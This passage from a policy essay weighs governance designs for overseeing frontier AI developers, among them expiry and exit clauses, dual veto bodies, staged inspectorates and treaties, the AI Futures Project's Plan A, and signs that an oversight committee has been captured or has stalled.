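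A body with an expiry date has to justify its existence again to be renewed. This works well for inspectors, who lose their right to enter a data centre when the law lapses, but badly for a committee that already controls a superintelligence, because nobody could make it leave. Developers can also try to outlast a body that will soon expire. One way to deal with both problems is to let emergency powers expire quickly while developers' duty to report and admit inspectors continues.

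A right of exit protects countries from a captured committee, but it also lets them leave one that is working well. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that some kinds of withdrawal can speed an organization's death, while the exit of a region's dominant country can lead to reform or bring countries back. An AI committee might have too little time to benefit from reform or returning members. If the United States left, most of the leading developers would leave with it. A sensible exit clause would keep existing halts in force until the notice period ended.

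A company board member who resigns in protest can alert the public, but the remaining members may be easier for the chief executive to persuade. The departing member's constituency should therefore be able to fill the seat at once.

### Combining the designs or building them in stages

A widened board and an all-developer committee could check each other. The committee could stop Alder's training run but not use its model, while Alder's board could use the model within the committee's limits. If the committee demanded a copy of the weights, the board could refuse and tell the public. A faction would then need to capture both bodies to control the model.

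Two bodies that can each veto a run will also stop more dangerous runs than one would, but they will block more safe ones too. If each stops 70% of dangerous runs and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, and their judgements are independent, together they would stop 91% of the dangerous runs (1 − 0.3²) and 19% of the safe ones (1 − 0.9²). If both relied on the same inspectors, they would tend to be wrong at the same time, and a second body would help less. The extra halts are worth accepting for the few largest runs, but they would be very annoying for ordinary product updates.

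The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers another combination in a scenario called Plan A, where action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, Plan A is a recommendation. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two governments would verify each other's compliance and prohibit AI from rapidly accelerating its own development. The data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their methods, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project aims to slow superintelligence down because it doesn't think people can prevent it.

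Plan A deals with concentrated power better than a single AGI project would, because no developer gets far ahead and nobody has to trust one committee to run everything. Published methods would also make cheating easier to detect. If the agreement broke down, however, many developers would be almost level, and each would know how to build what the others had. Alder's two-month lead would disappear, and every developer would find it too risky to stop first.

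Other designs come in stages, such as Forethought's joint project, which would start on temporary terms because people may later design a better world government with AGI's help. The project would fix each country's share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

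Major decisions, including what goals to give the AGI and whether to deploy it, would also require agreement from two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would therefore need at least five of its eight partners to agree, however large its share of the votes.

An inspectorate could start small, with companies sending outside evaluators' full reports to their boards, which would need no new law. A national law could then let inspectors order short pauses at every developer in the country. Later, a treaty could extend the inspections to China and add the power to impose long halts. This order is sensible because each stage produces evidence and trained inspectors for the next.

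This could easily take too long. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They may be wrong, but governments shouldn't wait until a later stage to establish the power to order an emergency pause. Each stage should also begin when models reach set capabilities, not on a set date, so that oversight gets stronger sooner if progress is faster.

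Temporary arrangements tend to last when they suit somebody powerful. If Alder's home government benefits from weak inspections, it can prolong talks about the next stage for years. The founding law could discourage this by tightening the limits on training until the members agree on new terms.

### How to tell that a body has failed

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, suggests judging an international organization by whether it still meets and still produces what it is supposed to, compared with its own past. An organization is stagnating if it keeps meeting while its output falls, and in decline if both meetings and output fall for a long time.

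Useful measures of an AI committee's output would include the number of inspections it finishes, the days between a warning and a vote, and the share of its orders that developers obey. Gray cautions that an organization can be busy and still achieve little. A captured committee's meetings and output may still look healthy, so outsiders also need to look at who benefits from its decisions.

| What outsiders can see | Likely problem | What might help |
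|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report faults, but members don't vote on them | Governments don't want to act | Political pressure, or a pause that stands until members vote |
| Members order inspections that nobody finishes | Too few engineers | More money and better pay |
| Halts fall mainly on one developer's rivals | Capture | An outside review of the inspectors' findings |
| Developers restart work before a halt ends | Weak enforcement | Penalties in the home country's law |
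| A company's board never refuses its managers anything | Capture, or managers who bring it only safe proposals | Direct access to staff and records |

Gray's distinction between weak political demand and a lack of capacity explains why the remedies in the top two rows differ. Hiring more inspectors adds capacity, but it won't help if governments ignore what the inspectors find.

A stalled organization can still be worth keeping. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid, lost its main purpose when the aid ran out in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which took on new work such as reviewing countries' economic policies. A stalled AI committee could likewise keep its legal powers, staff and chip register until governments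 wanted to use them again.

Dormancy is riskier with AI, though, because a developer can cite an inactive committee as proof of supervision. The founding law could define what counts as failure. If the committee went six months without finishing an inspection, for example, or failed to vote within 30 days of an urgent warning, its power to approve training runs could pass to national regulators. No run above the limit could then start until one of them had approved it.
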